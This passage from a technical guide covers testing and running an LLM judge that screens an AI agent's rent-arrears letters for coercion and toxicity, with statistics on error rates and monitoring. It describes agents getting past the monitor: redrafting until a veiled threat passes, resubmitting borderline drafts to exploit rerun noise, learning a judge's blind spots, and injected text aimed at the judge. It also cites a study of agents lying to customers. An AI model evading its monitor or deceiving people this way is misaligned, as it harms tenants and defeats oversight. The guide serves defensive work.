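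If the judge fails for a reason unrelated to the draft, the chance that the draft is coercive is still the base rate of 1%. At the costs above, that is ten times the threshold for human review. If the judge failed because it refused to read the draft, the chance of harm is higher still.

Sending every such draft straight to a person would waste reviewers' time, though. If the agent writes 10,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, a one-hour outage leaves 1,250 without a verdict, and reading them would take about 42 hours. Most will get a normal verdict once the service recovers. The gate should hold them, retry at increasing intervals, and refer a draft to a person only if it keeps failing or its deadline is close. A letter due today should be handled before a routine reminder.

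### Why streaming conflicts with screening

A chatbot that streams its answers must either delay the text or show it before the gate has finished checking it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options in Amazon Bedrock. In the default mode, the guardrail scans each chunk before releasing it, which adds a delay. In the other mode, the user gets each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background, so inappropriate text may appear before the guardrail blocks the rest. LiteLLM's judge likewise ends the stream after a failing verdict.

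Some systems reduce the delay by checking one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a buffer and checks it while the model writes the next part, so harmless answers arrive with little extra delay. Stopping unsafe answers early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the benchmark. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) scores every token and lets the builder choose how many harmful tokens to allow before stopping the answer. A low limit catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones.

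Neither method works well for coercion, because a threat like B's may not appear until the last sentence. A false block in mid-stream can also do harm. If the judge cut C off partway through its second sentence, Dana might read, "Your October rent of £1,150 is unpaid. If we do not receive it by 14 November, we will". The fragment is more menacing than the full letter because Dana has to guess the consequence. An agent that talks to tenants in live chat should therefore finish each message before the judge reads it, and show a typing indicator in the meantime.

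### Redrafting until the judge says yes

Automatic redrafting looks like a cheap way out of false blocks. If the judge blocks a draft, the agent writes another, and the loop continues until one passes. Let h be the share of drafts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-block rate. If every draft is an independent attempt with the same probabilities, then:

- share of drafts blocked: B = h × r + (1 − h) × f
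- expected drafts per message: 1 / (1 − B)
- harmful share of the messages sent: h × (1 − r) / (1 − B)

With the rates from the example of 10,000 drafts, the results are:

| | Coercion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts blocked | 48.5% | 31.6% |
| Expected drafts per message | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Harmful share of messages sent | 0% | 0.13% |

On paper, redrafting works well. It adds less than one extra draft per message, every letter eventually goes out, and the share of insulting letters falls from 1% to 0.13%. That is 13 in 10,000, slightly more than the 9 that would get through if the gate discarded blocked drafts, because each redraft is another chance for the gate to miss an insult.

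The calculation assumes that a second draft is independent of the first, but the agent writes it from the same instructions and the same judge reads it. If the judge blocks any draft that mentions court, every honest version of C will fail. The loop will run until the agent leaves out the court claim or reaches the retry limit.

Repeated errors on harmful drafts are worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages come from an instruction such as "Do whatever it takes to get the rent", and 90% of the agent's drafts for those messages are insulting. The agent never writes an insulting draft for the other messages. Suppose also that the judge has the same error rates for toxicity as before.

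For the 100 difficult messages, the judge blocks 85% of drafts. More than half of the 15% that pass are insults the judge missed (0.9 × 0.09 = 8.1% of all drafts). If the gate discards blocked drafts, about 8 insulting letters go out. If the agent redrafts until something passes, about 54 go out. The formula for independent drafts would have given 12. With a limit of three drafts per message, about 21 insulting letters go out and 61 messages go to a person.

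Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in computer programs. They had models write solutions to programming problems until one passed basic tests, then ran more thorough tests to find hidden bugs. More attempts could not reduce the chance that a passing program was wrong. Problems that took more attempts also tended to be harder, so a program that passed only after many attempts was more likely to be faulty. When they penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For some weak models it was zero, so it was better not to use them at all.

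One possible correction is to make the check stricter as the number of attempts grows. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) takes the best of several responses and accepts it only if its score is high enough. To keep bad responses from passing by luck, the study raised the required score from 0.26 for 4 responses to 0.75 for 32. A gate could likewise lower its blocking threshold with each redraft, but this wouldn't help if the judge gives polite threats a low score every time.

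Giving the agent the judge's reasons makes its second draft less random, which can help or hurt. If the judge flags the line about the employer as a threat, the agent may remove it or replace it with "We would prefer to settle this without involving anyone else." If the judge passes that sentence, Dana gets the same threat in vaguer words, and the judge's feedback led the agent to them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the loop repeats until the judge passes a draft.

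The problem gets worse if the builder uses the judge's verdicts to train the agent or adjust its prompt. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses. The pass rate would then rise whether the letters improved or the agent merely learned which threats the judge misses.

When a draft is blocked for coercion, it is safest to let the agent rewrite it only once. The agent should be given the offending line, the rule it breaks, and permission to send a plain reminder that mentions no consequence. If the rewrite fails, a person should see both versions. Reviewers should also occasionally compare a rewrite that passes with the original, because someone who reads only "without involving anyone else" may not realise that the first draft named Dana's employer.

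## Testing a gate before and after release

Published error rates don't reliably apply to rent letters, so a builder has to test the gate on the agent's own drafts. The builder should choose the drafts, label them and set the pass marks before running the judge, because it is tempting to change these choices after seeing the results.

### Collecting and labelling drafts

The test set should start with real drafts from the agent, along with the lease terms, rent account and earlier messages that the judge would receive. A builder can collect these during a trial in which the judge only logs its verdicts and a person approves each letter. A random sample of the drafts shows how often the gate would stop ordinary correspondence.

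Random sampling turns up too few polite threats to test on, for the same reason that training examples are scarce. The builder can get more by telling a test copy of the agent to pressure tenants, as Smith and colleagues did, or by rewriting real letters. Threats produced in these ways may be more obvious than real ones, so the builder should report recall separately for each kind.

The set also needs more near misses like drafts C and D. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether customer-service agents lie to customers when the company would profit from it. In 48 of the 112 cases in its KnownLieBench benchmark, the company is right to refuse the customer. Without such cases, a judge could score well by treating every refusal as a lie. For rent letters, the most useful near misses come in pairs, such as letter C with a lease that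 allows court action and again with one that doesn't, because a judge that gives both the same verdict isn't using the lease.

At least two people should label every draft independently, with the same context as the judge but without its verdict. They should answer the toxicity and coercion questions separately. In the KnownLieBench study, two annotators worked this way on 60 dialogues, then resolved their disagreements to reach consensus labels. The builder should also keep the original answers to show how often people disagree.

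Testing can show that some of the judge's questions are unusable. KnownLieBench had its judge mark explicit pressure or urgency, such as deadlines, but left that label out of the final verdicts because the judge's answers differed from people's in about a third of cases. The rubric's item on invented deadlines could have the same problem.

After the first run, people should reread the drafts on which the judge and the labels disagree. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did this for judges that looked for errors in answers based on source documents. The researchers had planted a false claim that each answer either adopted or avoided, and they counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer avoided it. They reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 the judge had found a different, genuine error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. Reviewers should also recheck some drafts on which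 the judge and the labels agree, or the corrections will mostly favour the judge.

### How many drafts to test

If the gate blocks none of 30 acceptable drafts, its true false-block rate could still be as high as about 11%, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval. *COGNIT-Guard* used this method for its error rates. The rule of three is a slightly more lenient shortcut. If a test finds no errors in n drafts, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

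| Test set with no errors | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 30 acceptable drafts | False-block rate below 10% |
| 300 acceptable drafts | False-block rate below 1% |
| 670 acceptable drafts | False-block rate below 0.45% |
| 30 harmful drafts | Recall above 90% |
| 60 harmful drafts | Recall above 95% |

The 0.45% row applies to each test in a gate that screens for both coercion and toxicity and has a combined limit of 0.9%. All these numbers assume that the gate makes no errors during testing. If it makes one false block, you need about 470 acceptable drafts to show that the false-block rate is below 1%. If it makes two, you need about 630.

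Estimates of a judge's recall and false-positive rate become more precise only slowly as the test set grows. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimated both rates on toxic comments from samples of 25 to 100. The spread of the estimates shrank with the square root of the sample size, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels. A judge that catches 90 of 100 harmful drafts probably has a true recall between 83% and 94%.

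The calculation treats every draft as separate evidence. Testing the gate on three hundred copies of the same rent reminder with different names would show almost nothing about how it treats a letter about arrears, so the sample should include each kind of letter the agent writes.

### Pass marks

The KnownLieBench study is an example of testing judges against pass marks. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with the human consensus, and people could reject at most 15% of its lie verdicts. It had to meet both marks on two sets of 30 dialogues. The researchers used the first set while developing the grading prompt and labelled the second only after they had finalized the prompt. Two of the five candidate judges passed.

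| Judge | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set | Lie verdicts that people rejected, both sets | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

All three failures came from the first set. Every judge did better on the second set, with Gemini's kappa rising from 0.64 to 1.00, so that set was probably easier. Each set had only 30 dialogues, so some of the results may be due to chance. The procedure is worth copying with larger sets.

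The marks suit a study of lying better than they suit a gate. The study calls its second measure a false-positive rate, but it is the share of the judge's lie verdicts that were wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and just meets the 15% limit on a test set in which half the drafts are harmful. It then blocks about 16% of the harmless drafts. If only 1% of real drafts are harmful, about 95% of its blocks will be mistakes.

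A gate needs marks for recall and the false-block rate, separately for each harm. For coercion, the property manager might require:

- a recall of at least 90% on harmful drafts, with polite threats like B also scored on their own
- a false-block rate on ordinary letters that is below 1% with 95% confidence
- a false-block rate of at most 10% on near misses like C and D

If near misses make up 5% of acceptable drafts, a 10% false-block rate on them adds half a percentage point to the overall rate. That is more than half of a 0.9% overall limit, so near misses may need a limit stricter than 10%.

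A builder who compares several judges on the same drafts and picks the one that scores highest will probably overestimate how good it is, because its high score is partly due to luck. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on one set of drafts and testing it on another.

### Rerun noise

Repeating a prompt can change a judge's verdict, as the toxicity tests showed. Builders usually set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeating a comparison changed 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at zero. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The study suggests that the remaining changes come from rounding in the provider's hardware and the way the provider batches requests.

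The changes occur mostly on close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs. The judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 pairs, and on the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed 32% of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run, so someone looking only at the ranking would not have noticed the disagreements.

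Because of this noise, an agent can get a borderline draft through the gate by resubmitting it. If the judge blocks a draft 80% of the time, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and an agent that submits the draft three times gets it through at least once 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The gate should therefore store each verdict and reuse it when the agent resubmits the same draft with the same context.

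The builder can measure the judge's noise without labeling any drafts, by running the judge on the test set at least three times and counting how often two runs disagree. This disagreement rate is the baseline for every later comparison. If two identical runs disagree on 5% of drafts, a new rubric that changes 6% of verdicts has had almost no measurable effect.

### Rewording the rubric

A good judge would apply a rule the same way if it were reworded without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with judges that read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The base policy had six rules, such as not sharing a user's data without authorisation.

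The researchers tested four low-cost judges on 500 records from two public benchmarks. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the others judged samples of 200 or 300. A separate model rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect the verdict. One rewrite changed the sentence structure, one swapped in synonyms such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", and one moved the exceptions to the front.

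Three annotators checked whether each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold for harm. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three agreed that it kept all six. About 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

The researchers also ran each judge three times with the original policy to measure rerun noise, and subtracted it:

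excess changes = changes after rewording − changes after an identical rerun

Results are in percentage points, except for rerun noise, which is a percentage. The last row shows a much larger judge, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The researchers added it to see whether a larger model would solve the problem.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three |
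|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The study's headline figure is 9.1 points, for DeepSeek when the exceptions were moved, although Gemini's figure for sentence structure is higher, at 10.4 points. Gemini also returned many unusable answers, and counting each as a changed verdict would raise its overall figure from 7.6 to 26.6 points. Without the correction for noise, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked the least stable of the small judges. Rewording changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, but most of those changes also happened without any rewording.

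In one case, an agent had republished material from a public-health website. People labelled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard, and DeepSeek called it safe in all three identical runs. When the exceptions were moved to the front of the policy, DeepSeek called it unsafe because the agent had not verified its authorisation to republish. The coercion question in the rent rubric depends on an exception for lawful steps, so where that exception appears could also affect the verdict on draft C.

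The judges did respond to the policy's meaning. Switching from a strict version to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, and all but one of the small judges' changes went from unsafe to safe. Alloula and colleagues had found that judges mostly ignored a changed policy, but they changed which topics were unsafe. Weng and colleagues instead told the judge which way to lean when in doubt, which may be easier to follow. They describe the judges' reactions to real and cosmetic changes as comparable in strength, but in their own figures the real changes had a much larger effect.

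Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites on clear cases, meaning records on which the strict and lenient human labels agreed. Leaving out the rewrites that moved exceptions lowers the range to 15% to 34%. These are shares of the changes, not of all verdicts, and they include rerun noise, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have 31% of its changes in this category even though rewording affected it no more than an identical rerun did. The excess over identical reruns on clear cases alone is more useful to a builder. It was 2.7 to 3.7 points for three of the small judges and 6.5 for Gemini's usable answers. For the three, this was close to the excess on ambiguous cases, so rewording affects clear decisions as well as hard ones.

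The ranking of the judges also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small judges under the first base policy, but the largest, 6.1 points, in a test with a second base policy and 150 records. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest in that test, 0.5 points. A builder therefore can't choose a stable judge from the published table and has to test candidates with the gate's own rubric.

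Weng and colleagues judged whole records of an agent's actions, typically about 600 tokens long and all in English, rather than single messages. Verdicts on rent letters might be steadier because a letter gives the judge less to interpret, or less steady because the rubric is more complicated than a six-rule policy.

A builder can repeat the test on a small scale by writing three equivalent versions of the rubric, having two colleagues confirm that they mean the same thing, and running the judge with each version on the labelled drafts. Weng and colleagues treated an excess of more than 5 points as large enough to matter in practice. That threshold is too high for a gate, because a rewording that makes the judge block another 1% of the acceptable drafts can double a false-block rate of 0.9%.

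Text written to fool the judge, such as a draft that contains instructions addressed to it, needs its own test.

### Each language separately

Dana's landlord may also write to tenants in Polish or Arabic, and a good result in English is weak evidence of how the gate will handle those letters. The evidence on judges in other languages is mixed.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether chatbots had given harmful help, and compared its verdicts with one person's labels on 185 replies. Kappa was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two, which the researchers call stable. With only 55 replies in Chinese and 55 in mixed text, a real drop in accuracy could be hard to detect, but the judge clearly worked in all three.

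Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with GPT-4o, an older model, in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*. Human experts wrote 801 Arabic prompts designed to draw unsafe replies from seven chatbots, then rated the replies. GPT-4o judged the replies correctly about 50% of the time and caught only about 22% of the unsafe ones. Roughly half of the replies were unsafe, so these figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the safe ones, which is no better than flagging replies at random.

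Something other than language may explain the difference. The two studies used different judges, and Zhou and colleagues gave theirs the original harmful request as a reference. A quarter of the Arabic prompts concerned religious and cultural norms that GPT-4o may have applied differently from the raters. Abed and colleagues also give few details about the judge's instructions and report no English result for comparison.

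A gate could show either result, so it needs to be tested on separate labelled drafts in each language and meet the same pass marks. Fluent speakers should write some of the threats, because a translation of B may not sound like a threat a landlord would make in that language. Until the gate has passed in a language, a person should approve the letters written in it.

### Monitoring after release

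Reviewing only blocked drafts shows the gate's precision but not which harmful drafts it missed. People also need to read a random sample of the drafts that passed and label them themselves, because the gate's own judge would miss the same threats again.

Misses are hard to find by randomly sampling the drafts that pass. If 1% of drafts are harmful and the gate stops 90% of those, only about one in 1,000 passed drafts is harmful. The builder can add a second sample of passed drafts that contain both a demand and an unwelcome consequence, where polite threats are most likely. This sample isn't random, so its harm rate doesn't apply to all passed drafts, and the builder needs to count the two samples separately.

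The builder should repeat the full test whenever the agent, the judge or the rubric changes. A new agent matters even if the judge stays the same, because a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a judge separated right answers to biology questions from wrong ones, using recall minus the false-positive rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same judge scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A new agent may likewise write threats in a style that the judge detects less well.

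The judge can also change even if the builder changes nothing. When Weng and colleagues repeated part of their study later, Gemini 3 Flash's rerun noise had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, and its excess changes on usable answers had fallen from 7.6 to 3.2 points. They suggest that providers may have updated the models in the meantime. A builder could detect such a change by running a fixed set of labelled drafts every week and comparing the number of changed verdicts with the usual rerun noise.

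Weng and colleagues also propose a standard record of each test, called a Judge Card. It lists the exact model version, date, policy, temperature, handling of unusable answers and results. If a gate starts blocking more letters, its builder can use the card to check what has changed since the last test.

### Estimating the harm rate from the block rate

The share of drafts that the gate blocks is usually a poor guide to the share that are harmful, because it includes false blocks and leaves out misses. If the builder knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for the share of drafts blocked corrects for both:

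harm rate = (block rate − false-block rate) / (recall − false-block rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form and notes that it assumes recall is higher than the false-block rate. If the two were equal, the judge would block harmful and acceptable drafts at the same rate, so the block rate would not depend on how many drafts were harmful.

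The toxicity judge from the earlier example has a recall of 0.91 and a false-block rate of 0.31. If it blocks 32% of drafts, the harm rate is (0.32 − 0.31) / (0.91 − 0.31) = 0.01 / 0.60, or about 1.7%. The block rate should count only first drafts, since redrafts of blocked letters would distort it.

Small errors in the false-block rate change this estimate a lot. If the true false-block rate is 30% instead of 31%, the harm rate is 3.3%, and if it is 32%, the harm rate is zero. Suppose the builder measured the judge's error rates on 100 harmful and 100 acceptable drafts, then ran it on 10,000 new ones. The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the 95% confidence interval gives a range from 0% to about 15%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-block rate, so most of any extra labelling should go to acceptable drafts. Even if the builder knew both error rates exactly, the estimate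 from 10,000 drafts would be uncertain by about ±1.5 percentage points.

Reading a random sample would work better. If two people read 200 drafts and found three harmful ones, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 4.3%, much narrower than the judge's. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in general and found that a judge helps most when it is accurate and the two outcomes are about equally common. For all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels to correct the judge gave a less precise estimate than using the same number of labels directly. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

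Harmful drafts are rare, so the judge must be very accurate to beat direct labelling. If 1% of drafts are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, Lee and colleagues' condition requires a false-block rate below about 0.7%. A judge that meets the strictest pass marks would qualify, but the toxicity judge in the example falls far short.

The correction also assumes that the judge's recall and false-block rate are the same on new drafts as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if harmful drafts become more or less common, as long as those two rates hold. Fiedler's results show how this assumption can fail when a different model writes the text. The resulting errors are larger when the gap between recall and the false-block rate is small, because the formula divides by that gap.

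### Certifying that harm is below a limit

A builder may care less about the exact harm rate than about whether it is below some limit. Feng and colleagues turn the same correction into a test with a controlled risk of approving an unsafe system. People label a small set of outputs to measure the judge's recall and false-block rate, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The test then works out what block rate the judge would produce if the harm rate were exactly at the limit:

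block rate at the limit = false-block rate + (recall − false-block rate) × limit

The system passes only if its actual block rate is below this rate by at least a safety margin. The margin allows for chance variation in the large set and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and it is larger when there are few human labels. With a margin set for a 5% risk, a system whose harm rate is at the limit should pass only about one time in 20.

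Suppose the property manager wants to show that fewer than 5% of drafts are insulting. If exactly 5% were, the same toxicity judge would block 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 34%, of drafts. The actual block rate of 32% is lower, but with 100 harmful and 100 acceptable labelled drafts the margin of error is about 7 points, so the agent would pass only if the rate were below 27%. If the manager knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be less than 1 point and the agent would pass. To pass using labelled drafts, the manager would need about 1,600 acceptable ones. The sample of 200 drafts that people read themselves would already have been enough, because its upper limit of 4.3% is below 5%.

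Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies. It kept the risk of wrongly approving a system near the intended 5%, but it beat human labels alone only when the judge was good. Methods that use the judge to refine a human estimate, without modelling the judge's two error rates, usually did even better. Feng and colleagues' test has the advantage of showing whether a poor result comes from the system or from a judge that isn't accurate enough.

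The test assumes the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for coercion. It also relies on approximations, and Feng and colleagues warn that these may become inaccurate when failures are rare. For a gate on rent letters, where perhaps one draft in 100 is harmful, the builder should check any such certificate against a random sample of drafts that people have read.
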